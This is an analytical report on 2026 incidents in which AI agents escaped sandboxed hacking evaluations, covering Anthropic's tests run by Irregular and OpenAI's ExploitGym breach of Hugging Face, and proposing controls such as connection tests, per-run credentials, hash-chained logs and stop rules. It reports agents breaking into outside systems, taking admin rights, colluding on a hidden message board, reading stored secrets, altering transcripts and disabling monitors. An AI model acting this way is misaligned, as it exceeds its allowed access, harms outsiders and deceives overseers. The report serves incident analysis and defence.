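Even an "offline" test usually needs one connection, because the sandbox has to reach the model on the developer's servers. The tester must close every other route in such a test. But Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, since real attackers have it. The tester and the developer therefore have to agree on whether an open connection is a normal part of a given test or a dangerous fault.

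Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, but neither company has published what it believed the other had done. In November Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg that the firm had not configured the isolation controls for the tests and had fixed this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). Anthropic most likely wrote its prompt assuming that Irregular had closed the connection. A developer and its cloud provider can have the same kind of misunderstanding.

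Trying to reach an outside server from inside the sandbox before each run would have exposed the mistake, because the attempt should fail. This check takes seconds, but it has to cover more than the machine on which the model starts. Anthropic found that in one of the incidents, Claude got online with credentials it had discovered inside the environment. A connection test from the starting machine alone might have missed that route.

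In four of the runs, the fictional target's name matched the address of a real website. Irregular normally checks for such clashes when it builds a test, but missed this one because the site was little known. It now recommends repeating the check before each run, because people register new addresses all the time. A more reliable solution is an address ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register it. But a model may recognise such an address as artificial and behave differently, so a tester might prefer to buy the matching real address and leave it empty.

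The remaining safeguard was transcript review. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests live, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the tests had finished. A sample would probably miss six runs out of 141,006, and a later review could not stop a test while it was running.

Irregular gives reasons why its monitoring missed the break-ins. Its tests involve thousands of simulations, usually with a turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. Ordinary monitoring software also flags most of what the model is supposed to do in a hacking test, because that activity looks suspicious. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

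This is only partly convincing. Software may struggle to distinguish a permitted attack from a forbidden one, but in a test that is meant to be offline, any connection to a public address is a fault, whatever the model is doing. In the run that worried Anthropic most, Claude reached the internet at about its 30th action but did not publish the software that harmed outsiders until around its 1,400th. Stopping the run automatically at the first outside connection would have prevented about 98 per cent of its 1,881 actions.

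Another control failed on Anthropic's side. In the January run, the model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort because the task had become impossible. A fault in Anthropic's harness, the program that passes the model's commands to the sandbox, prevented it from stopping. The model started looking elsewhere only after that, and broke into an outsider's machine. It tried to abort seven more times during the run.

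Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures. By September it also blamed the models for disregarding evidence that their targets were real. It still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

### What testers must now do, and how they could prove it

Anthropic paused hacking tests that outside organisations were running on its unreleased models. It resumed them after asking every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Anthropic also follows these practices internally, with good reason, because a scan of its own recent tests found that models had made use of misconfigured sandboxes, although none of these cases compromised an outside system. Anthropic has not published how it checks that partners comply, so the records suggested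 below are inferred from what each practice requires.

By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model, and the tester must verify this before every evaluation. The output of the connection test is better proof than a ticked box on a form, if it shows the time, the result from each machine and a fingerprint of the configuration. An auditor can then confirm that nobody changed the settings between the check and the run. Since a failed connection may only mean that the outside server was down, the tester should occasionally open the connection on purpose and confirm that the test detects it. The firewall's log of attempted connections would cover the period after the check, which can be long, since the seven runs each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

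Anthropic also wants the tester to have the model look for ways out of the sandbox, first by examining the configuration and then by trying to escape under close human supervision. The tester would keep the transcript of the attempt as a record, with the supervisor's name and the sandbox version. This practice is the most likely to find a hidden route such as the credentials in Irregular's environment. But it takes time, and a tester with 48 hours to deliver results may be tempted to rely on last month's attempt. An auditor should therefore check that the sandbox version in the record matches the one the tester used.

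Testers must confirm that each task is solvable, because a model that cannot reach its target often looks for another way to finish. A tester could keep a solution that worked on the same version of the task and a reply received from the target just before the run. These records would not have prevented the January incident, because the target became unreachable during the run. The tester also needs to check periodically during the run that the target still responds, and to rehearse the abort command beforehand.

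The API keys that give access to the model must stay outside the sandbox, because the model could otherwise copy a key and use it elsewhere. Usually, a relay outside the sandbox adds the key to each request. The tester can search the sandbox for the key and keep a record of the result, while the developer's usage log should show requests only from the relay's address. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole an evaluator's key in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. That key worked only for public models, but a key to an unreleased model without its safeguards would be far more useful to attackers.

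Every prompt must state which targets and actions are allowed and where the network boundary lies. Anthropic wants these phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims about the environment. If somebody leaves the connection open, a claim that there is no internet access becomes false, but the instruction still applies.

A saved copy of the prompt proves that the tester gave the instruction, but not that the model will obey it. Anthropic replayed parts of Claude Mythos 5's transcript with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder came right before its next action, but only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. These replays began in the middle of an attack, so a boundary stated at the start might work better. Even so, a tester that can close the connection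 shouldn't rely on a prompt instead.

During the run, the tester must monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity. If the model leaves its scope, the monitor must alert a person and end the exercise. An empty alert log could mean that the model stayed within its scope or that the monitor was off. The tester can check that the monitor is working by sending a harmless request to a forbidden address, then recording how long the run takes to stop and who responds to the alert.

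A model's written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic ran one of its after-the-fact monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents, but it built them after the incidents, so this is weaker evidence that they will catch a different kind of failure.

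Some tests will still need the internet. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. For such tests on unreleased models, Anthropic plans to work out with the tester whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its scope. The tester's proof that the monitor can stop a run is the most important record when the test isn't isolated from the internet.

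### Who builds a test and who approves it

Under these practices, testers still largely check their own work. Irregular chose the fictional company's name, searched for clashes and built the environment. Segregation of duties would require someone else, such as an Anthropic engineer or a second firm, to run the connection test and approve the start of testing. The approval record would name both the builder and the checker, so an auditor could see if they were the same person.

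Anthropic had a related problem with its training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error, earning rewards for success. A badly built task can reward the model for cheating. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspect environments, but a person had to judge each case, and faults accumulated faster than staff could fix them.

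In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. The environments' owners used the time to test and repair them, while other teams rebuilt the review process. Anthropic flagged over 10 per cent of the environments for problems such as rewards for cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It resumed training on each of these only after the environment had been repaired and had passed a new review.

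Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some of the monitors' correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. It has not published whether those reviewers had built the environments or worked on the same teams as the people who did.

The person who built an environment knows the task best and can often explain why a warning is harmless, but also wants the environment to be used. A reviewer from another team has less reason to dismiss the warning but may not understand the task. Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissals and expects to work more closely with environment owners to make the monitors more accurate. This seems sensible as long as the owner explains the warning and someone else decides whether to dismiss it.

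Suppose monitors flag 100 environments and reviewers dismiss 60 of the warnings. An engineer who took no part in those decisions re-examines all 60 and finds real faults in 12, so one dismissal in five was wrong. If a single reviewer made nine of the 12 mistakes, that reviewer may need training or more time. If the mistakes are spread evenly, the problem may be the criteria. This check is possible only if the log records who dismissed each warning and why, and who owned the environment.

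### The incidents at Meta and Google

A spokesperson confirmed on 5 August that Meta's Muse Spark model had exploited a flaw in another company's systems, according to a news report quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). The fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, as in Anthropic's case (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Meta learned of the incident from Irregular and promised a full retrospective, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. OpenAI also had a similar incident at Irregular, separate from the Hugging Face attack.

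Google did not confirm until 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems during one of Irregular's tests in May. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reported that Irregular had told the relevant developers in late July and considered the four AI labs' cases to be the same issue. Google therefore appears to have known for about seven weeks before confirming it. In August, ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* had publicly hinted at Google's involvement by noting that Irregular's website listed Google as a customer.

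Constantin argues that one misconfigured test environment is a supplier management problem and should alarm people less than four separate failures would. That is a fair account of the cause, but four developers relied on the same firm to isolate its tests. According to public accounts, only Anthropic discovered the fault by reading its own transcripts, though the other three could have run the same search. When developers share a tester, one mistake can affect all of them, so each has a reason to want the others' findings quickly.

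### Irregular's account and METR's investigation

Irregular published its account on 14 August, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). It had disabled the affected test and reviewed the relevant logs. It was also expanding human review of what models do during tests and setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It promised to document each test's setup more clearly with customers and publish a white paper on best practices.

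Irregular traced the issue to "a single evaluation scenario", but Anthropic reported that each of its incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular may have meant only the scenario with the shared name, which is the focus of its post. The difference matters because disabling one scenario does not close a connection that others also use. Irregular also wrote that it had waited for all relevant customers to comment publicly, but Google's confirmation came five weeks later.

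Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". He objected that Irregular gave no dates, named no one responsible for the fixes and set no criteria for verifying them. Irregular also declared that there were no active issues while its audit was still under way. The criticism seems justified. Irregular could answer much of it by publishing connection-test results, which need not reveal anything about a customer's model.

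METR has signed an agreement with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents and may produce an independent account of them. The agreement lets METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it. The initial term is eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend. METR appears to have published no findings by early November 2026. Its report of 5 November, on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research, belongs to a separate investigation, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* noted.

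Anthropic's description of the agreement covers its own transcripts and employees. It does not mention access to Irregular's configuration records, which would be the best evidence of when the connection was first open and who was supposed to close it.

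## Logs and alerts in OpenAI's test systems, May to July 2026

The OpenAI incident that led Anthropic to search its own transcripts happened in OpenAI's research environment, with no outside tester involved. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests how well a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. The isolation around the tests failed, and AI agents reached the internet. To look for answers to the test, they broke into Hugging Face, where people share AI models and data. In its technical report of 26 August 2026, OpenAI describes several warnings that its staff or tools had picked up in the weeks before the incident.

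A log helps stop an incident only if a system records the event, the record ties it to one actor, somebody with authority sees it, and that person acts. Suppose a test run contacts an outside server. If the firewall logs only the connections it refuses, it won't record this one. If the log entry names an account that 400 runs share, nobody knows which run to stop. If the alert goes to an engineer who can't stop tests, the engineer has to find somebody who can. And if that person assumes odd traffic is normal in a hacking test, the run continues.

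### What failed at each date

The judgements in this table are inferred from OpenAI's account.

| Date in 2026 | Recorded | Tied to one actor | Seen by someone with authority | Acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| 27 June | Yes | To an evaluation | Unclear | No |
| 5 July | Yes | Partly | Yes, but without the earlier findings | Partly |
| 11–13 July | Yes, in transcripts | Only afterwards | No | No |
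| 19 July | Yes | After some hours | Yes | Yes, after five and a half hours |

From 12 May, agents left each other notes in Artifactory, a service that OpenAI hosted so that agents could install software packages. The notes grew into a message board that nobody at OpenAI had planned. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. That team knew about the board, but the leaders who handled the next security incident, on 5 July, did not. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* is therefore imprecise when it reports that the company "knew in late May". OpenAI has not published which team it was or whom that team told.

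On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about network scanning inside the research environment. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that its agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. By then two groups at OpenAI had separately found the board, but neither group's discovery reached the leaders who needed to know about it eight days later.

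The on-call staff may have reasoned that scanning is normal in a hacking test, a difficulty Irregular also described in monitoring its own tests. But messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep apart are not normal in any test. A critic on LessWrong objected in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* that the report includes no reasoning by employees, so outsiders can't tell whether the staff misread the evidence or lacked some of it. Agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory the evening before the decision, and because of the decision they kept those rights until 5 July.

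Heavy use by the agents made Artifactory unavailable late on 4 July, and responders investigating the outage the next day found an administrator-level compromise. With an automatic alert for every new administrator account, they could have learned of this on 26 June, when agents created two. The responders took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

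OpenAI's records for 6 July include three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service. These failures showed that the block was working, but also that something was still trying to get past it. The first successful connection came at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. If the leaders had known what the internal team saw in May, they would have had good reason to ask, before allowing testing to resume, whether the rebuild had closed every route to the internet.

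During the break-in, from 11 to 13 July, OpenAI was recording the agents' actions and written reasoning, but nobody was reading them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was already using software to monitor models' reasoning in many of its training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations.

Hugging Face noticed the attack and disclosed it on 16 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI had no known reason to suspect itself, but a company that runs hacking tests could routinely search its outbound traffic for the address of any well-known service that reports a break-in.

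At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual requests by accounts connected to Artifactory. The alert did not link the requests to an evaluation, so responders had to do that themselves. At 14:43, agents got into a store of OpenAI's passwords and keys and read 956 of them. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

Comparing the two companies' records revealed the link to Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, and had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

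OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in its blog post of the same day that they "should have". "Should have" is fairer, at least for 27 June, when a correct alert reached people whose job was to respond to it.

### One credential for many agents

OpenAI had deliberately given many of its research workloads the same Artifactory credential. When the credential is only meant to let agents download software, sharing it avoids the work of creating and withdrawing thousands of accounts. But as with a login that several contractors share, nobody can tell from the log which user did what.

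Suppose 400 test runs share an account called "package-reader", and the log shows that package-reader wrote a file at 14:02:10. The network address might narrow the source to a machine that hosts 20 of the runs. An investigator could then search those 20 transcripts for a command issued at about that time. This works if the clocks agree and the transcripts are complete, but it may take hours, and the agents can keep working while the investigator reads.

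Revoking package-reader would also stop the other 399 runs, so a responder who isn't sure will be tempted to wait. If each run has its own credential, the responder can cut off one run in seconds, even before confirming a problem.

Agents in this incident posted credentials on the message board for others to use, so separate credentials alone aren't enough. The developer can prevent agents from using each other's credentials by making each one work only from the sandbox it was issued to, and only until that run ends.

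On 5 and 6 July OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads. However, agents could then write to parts of the rebuilt service without logging in, so those writes weren't linked to any account. A developer that removes a shared login also has to refuse anonymous requests, or it becomes even harder than before to tell who did what.

### Keeping the record out of the agents' reach

Anyone who misbehaves has a reason to alter the log of their actions, so the people and AI agents being logged must not control the log. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to tamper with their own message logs to mislead automated graders, although none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. The 956 secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the security monitoring tool's sensors. OpenAI does not report that agents used these credentials,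 but someone who holds such credentials may be able to switch a sensor off. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two cases in October in which agents doing internal coding work disabled or weakened safety monitoring.

The first protection is to send each log entry immediately to a separate system, where the sandbox can add entries but not read, change or delete them. Different people should administer the two systems. An agent that takes over its sandbox can then stop sending entries or send false ones, but it can't read or alter those it has already sent.

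The second is append-only storage, where new entries can be added but old ones cannot be changed or deleted until a set date. This applies even to the log's administrators, provided that none of them can shorten the period.

The third, a hash chain, makes any alteration visible. A hash function, H, turns an input into a short number, like the software fingerprints that remote attestation relies on. The system calculates the hash of each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

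h_i = H(h_(i-1), entry_i)

Here entry_i is the log's i-th entry, h_i is its hash, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. Each hash feeds into the next, so changing an old entry changes all the hashes after it.

In this invented example, which is small enough to check by hand, each entry is a four-digit code. The first two digits give the run and the last two give the event. H is the remainder when (31 × the previous hash + the code) is divided by 997. The starting value is 100.

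| Entry | Code | Calculation before dividing | Hash | Hash if the second code becomes 1203 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 12 starts | 1201 | 31 × 100 + 1201 = 4,301 | 313 | 313 |
| Run 12 contacts an outside server | 1207 | 31 × 313 + 1207 = 10,910 | 940 | 936 |
| Run 12 ends | 1202 | 31 × 940 + 1202 = 30,342 | 432 | 308 |

Suppose an agent changes the code 1207 to 1203, which stands for a permitted software download. An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 308 at the end instead of 432, and knows that somebody has altered the log.

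An agent with full control of the log could also recalculate the hashes, leaving a consistent chain that ends in 308, so the logging system has to regularly copy its latest hash to a place the agent can't reach. If the copied hash is 432, the mismatch shows that the log was rewritten. The copy would also reveal that the last entry had been deleted, which would otherwise leave a valid chain ending in 940. If the system makes a copy every minute, the agent can still alter entries written since the last copy, up to a minute's worth, without being noticed.

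The function in the example is too simple for real use because an intruder could replace 1207 with 2204 and still get the hash 940. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

Even a perfect hash chain can't reveal an event that no system recorded or an entry that was false from the start. If a compromised machine originally reports the outside connection as 1203, the chain correctly ends in 308 and every check succeeds. The best remedy is a second record from a different source, such as a firewall's log, which might contain the outside connection that the machine left out.

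OpenAI's report doesn't mention append-only storage or hash chains. Both are useful for investigations, but they would not have changed the outcome on 27 June, when the on-call staff had received a genuine alert.

### Who may stop a run

OpenAI's use of "advised" for 27 June leaves it unclear whether the on-call staff could have stopped the evaluation themselves. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says they "determined" that it did not need to stop, while The Next Web says they "decided". The difference affects who was responsible, because if the staff had the power to stop it, they misjudged the situation, but if they could only make a recommendation, somebody else either accepted it or never heard about it.

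According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects worrying activity. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this new rule, the staff who let the run continue on 27 June because they saw no need to stop it would have needed proof that it was harmless.

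If OpenAI had paused its agents within an hour of the alert on 19 July, they would have stopped by 13:03, which was an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the stored secrets. But the responders would have needed to know which runs to pause, and on the day they took more than an hour to find out.

A rule like this will cause some unnecessary pauses, and the teams that lose time will complain. Responders may then start dismissing alerts as false too quickly, as Anthropic's reviewers did with warnings about training environments. As with those warnings, somebody else should re-examine the dismissed alerts.

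The rule for restarting a run should be stricter than the rule for stopping one, because an unnecessary pause wastes some computing time, whereas an unwise restart can put outsiders at risk, as happened on 7 July. It makes sense to let any responder stop a run but to require approval from someone outside the team that wants the results before it restarts. That person should first search for earlier reports about the same system. In August, OpenAI promised to clarify who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, but it does not appear to have published which jobs have these powers.

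Responders also need to find everything they want to stop. By 23 July OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work involving the family of models behind the attack, but on 29 July they found and shut down another version. In August OpenAI was building a tool to halt evaluations by type across the company, and another to end them automatically if nobody answered an alert.

### OpenAI's estimate of what its monitors would have caught

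OpenAI estimates that if the reasoning monitors it was using in August had been running in July, they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to make those monitors better at recognising such behaviour, so the version in use elsewhere in July might have done worse.

OpenAI gave more detail on 29 October in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). It had replayed the recorded activity through its newer monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, points out that nobody has published an independent check of the replay.

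It is also unclear where the replay starts. In OpenAI's timeline, the agents regained internet access at 00:06 on 8 July and first obtained internal data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July. An alert half an hour after that first connection would have given OpenAI roughly 76 hours to respond. The lower figure suggests that the replay counts from a later escape, on the night of 9 July. If so, either the monitors missed the earlier connection or OpenAI did not include it in the test.

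A real case from September is better evidence than a replay, which cannot test how people respond to an alert. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused this type of training for its most advanced models while it strengthened containment. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, so a warning 30 hours ahead would have helped only if people had also responded differently.

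### Changes since August

Since August, OpenAI has required monitoring of all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July attack. For its more capable Astra models, the requirement covers every use that involves tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running a model, which gives research teams a reason to ask for exceptions.

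The system described in October has four layers, so that OpenAI can check ordinary activity lightly and suspicious cases more closely. Simple detectors first look for worrying patterns inside the model. A second AI model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions, and an investigating agent can review the monitored agent's whole history. For sensitive work, a final automated stage compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person. This comparison could expose a transcript that was already false when it was recorded, which a hash chain cannot do.

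Because the simple detectors may miss unfamiliar behaviour, OpenAI also passes on a random 5 per cent of the activity they don't flag. A single worrying passage that the detectors missed would have a 95 per cent chance of going no further. If a run produced 20 such passages, the chance that the sample missed all of them would be about 36 per cent. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the most advanced training runs and internal coding work skip this stage and go straight to the second model, which checks them at the end of each turn. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. Even then, an agent could have about 90 minutes between a forbidden action and a pause, because the targets for alerting and deciding are half an hour each.

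On 16 September OpenAI also published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a procedure for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which models misbehave, along with six reports. An internal team that saw something like the message board of late May could now follow this procedure, but its warning would still have to reach the people who can stop a run.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), the company now monitors its frontier models in all internal deployments that use tools. It has also concluded that it should train such models without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the new environment.

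These statements about coverage come from OpenAI, and its October disclosure gives reason to check them. Besides the two agents that disabled or weakened monitoring, the company had seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. Like Anthropic's approval log, the monitoring records omit whatever bypassed them, so OpenAI would have to compare them with a separate list of everything running on its computers to find what they missed.

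## What outside investigators could check at OpenAI

Most of what the public knows about how OpenAI handled the July incident comes from OpenAI. One exception is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), in which three outsiders reconstructed what the agents did and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI models under control even if they work against their developers.

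The investigators' report and OpenAI's, both published on 26 August, offer only limited corroboration of each other. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their task. OpenAI drew on the investigators' work when writing its own report.

### The terms of the inquiry

On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, and whether they hid their actions or worked together. OpenAI added a seventh, whether the test itself had contributed. The answer was useful, although the question could have been a way to blame the test. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and the agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks.

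OpenAI also set the period the inquiry covered, 26 June to 13 July. It chose 26 June because a model gained administrator rights over Artifactory that day, and 13 July because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. These dates make sense for studying the attack, but they exclude the internal team's discovery in late May and the theft of OpenAI's stored secrets on 19 July. The alert of 27 June falls within the period, but none of the seven questions asked how staff responded to it. The inquiry therefore gives no independent support for OpenAI's account of why the evaluation continued. OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies were also out of scope.

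The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI limited the public report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and withheld some details of how it had trained the main model. Its feedback also led to changes in emphasis and tone. The investigators state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their statement is better evidence than an assurance from OpenAI, but it covers only redactions and doesn't address what the agreed questions kept them from examining.

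METR took no fee, but accepted about $400,000 in free credits for using OpenAI's models. METR could probably have paid for these, since it had raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August. OpenAI's other help was harder to replace. The company let the investigators process up to 400 million tokens a minute, and gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that interfere with reading about hacking.

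### Six days on the premises

The investigators planned a single visit of two days. OpenAI invited them back twice because they had pointed out gaps in the data.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | No confident conclusions; the full set of agents' messages arrived late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | The investigators found that this set held only a minority of the relevant activity |
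| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | They confirmed that the set was nearly complete and discovered altered transcripts |

OpenAI chose the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. It later estimated that they contained roughly 30 per cent of the agents' activity in the attack. For the third visit it used a simpler rule, selecting ExploitGym runs that mentioned the main message board. An investigator should prefer a rule like this because others can repeat the search and see what it would miss.

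To test how complete the larger set was, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and searched it for the run that produced each one. They found the run for 99 of them. If the set had contained the runs behind only 95 per cent of messages, the chance of finding at least 99 would have been about 4 per cent. The test doesn't cover messages that agents exchanged elsewhere, and many transcripts lacked part of a run, often because the agent's computing environment had reset. The investigators estimate that they had a bit over 90 per cent of the activity on the board.

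The investigators read the transcripts and ran their analyses at OpenAI, probably for confidentiality. The transcripts contained the raw reasoning of an unreleased model, and OpenAI restricted quotation from them to protect its intellectual property. The investigators edited drafts, wrote data requests and negotiated redactions elsewhere. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, which they could have done by video.

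None of this work appears to have required being near a particular machine. OpenAI could have supplied managed laptops with access that expired after the inquiry, although it would then have had less control over who else saw the screen. Remote access would also have helped the investigators check details while editing off site. They could not confirm whether one agent had run an experiment it had agreed to, because the transcript was at OpenAI.

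### What the records could establish

Outside investigators had enough access to reconstruct the outline of the attack. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. A search of the transcripts found a few agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried.

OpenAI had reported that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*. After their inquiry, Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. An AI analysis of 100 agents' reasoning identified this as the main motive for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or other agents' records as the main motive for about 30. But the investigators had no time to check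 the analysis carefully, and most of the agents showed an interest in both.

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model. OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted that model, so the investigators could not test the explanation on it. They could read what it had done, but could not change the task and see whether it would do the same again.

The volume of text also limited what the investigators could check themselves. If the 1,300 transcripts averaged 2 million tokens, which is plausible because many were longer, someone reading 300 tokens a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 72 years to read them all. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

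These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had supplied the other 5 per cent of the attackers. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had used a harmless description to disguise malicious code it submitted to Hugging Face. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies from Sol but could not rule them out. Having an unrelated, openly available model also read the transcripts on OpenAI's own machines would have reduced this risk without sending them to a competitor.

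### Altered transcripts as evidence

Agents had altered passages in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. The alterations they found were small, obvious experiments, but more skilful ones would have been harder to notice.

A transcript is usually the best evidence of an agent's conduct because it shows the agent's reasoning alongside its actions. But if the agent can influence the machine that produces the transcript, the transcript is closer to self-reporting, and a hash chain can't expose an entry that was false from the start.

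If a transcript shows an agent breaking into a server, the break-in probably happened, because the agents wanted their records to look legitimate. A harmless command in a transcript is weaker evidence that the agent did nothing else, so an investigator has to check it against a record outside the agent's control before relying on it. Wijk and colleagues were able to make one such comparison, since Hugging Face's own report and the transcripts agree on when the agents lost access to its systems.

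Comparing the agents' reasoning with the record of their actions can also expose alterations to that record. These agents were inclined to alter the record but seemingly not their reasoning, so the two could contradict each other. Investigators can't count on this with future models.

Even a small share of altered transcripts matters to an auditor who works from samples. With 7 per cent of transcripts altered, a random sample of 20 has about a 77 per cent chance of including at least one. The auditor may not recognise it, since the investigators' first automated search for deception missed these alterations. In October METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure.

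### Whether the inquiry was independent

Critics argue that the terms were too restrictive for the inquiry to count as independent. OpenAI set the dates, supplied the data and could redact the result. It could also decline to invite the same people next time. Some critics contrast this with air-crash investigations, in which a public body decides what to examine.

Wijk and colleagues concede that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions. They argue that bringing in outsiders early is very valuable, and that OpenAI set a strong precedent by admitting them while its own investigation was still under way and by sharing more data when they asked.

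OpenAI's willingness to fill the gaps with more transcripts is a good reason to trust the reconstruction of the attack. It does less to justify the limited scope of the investigation, because more transcripts don't help with a question the investigators had agreed not to ask. The investigation could also set a low standard if the next developer treats a short list of agreed questions as normal.

METR published its own standard on 28 July, the day before the agreement. The first column below lists the access METR wants for a full inquiry, according to The Decoder's summary.

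| Access for a full inquiry | Access in this inquiry |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | Nearly complete transcripts of the agents on the main message board, 7–13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| AI searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed questions |
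| For a deeper inquiry, retraining without parts of the data to see what changes | Outside the agreed questions |

METR accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months and that a narrower one can provide basic facts sooner. Its list mainly concerns why a model misbehaved. To check whether OpenAI's staff followed their procedures on 27 June, an investigator would also need the alert, staff messages about it, and interviews with the people on call.

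### The Frontier Risk Report

Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review non-public evidence about how each company controlled its agents. METR published the resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) in May and wrote a private report for each company.

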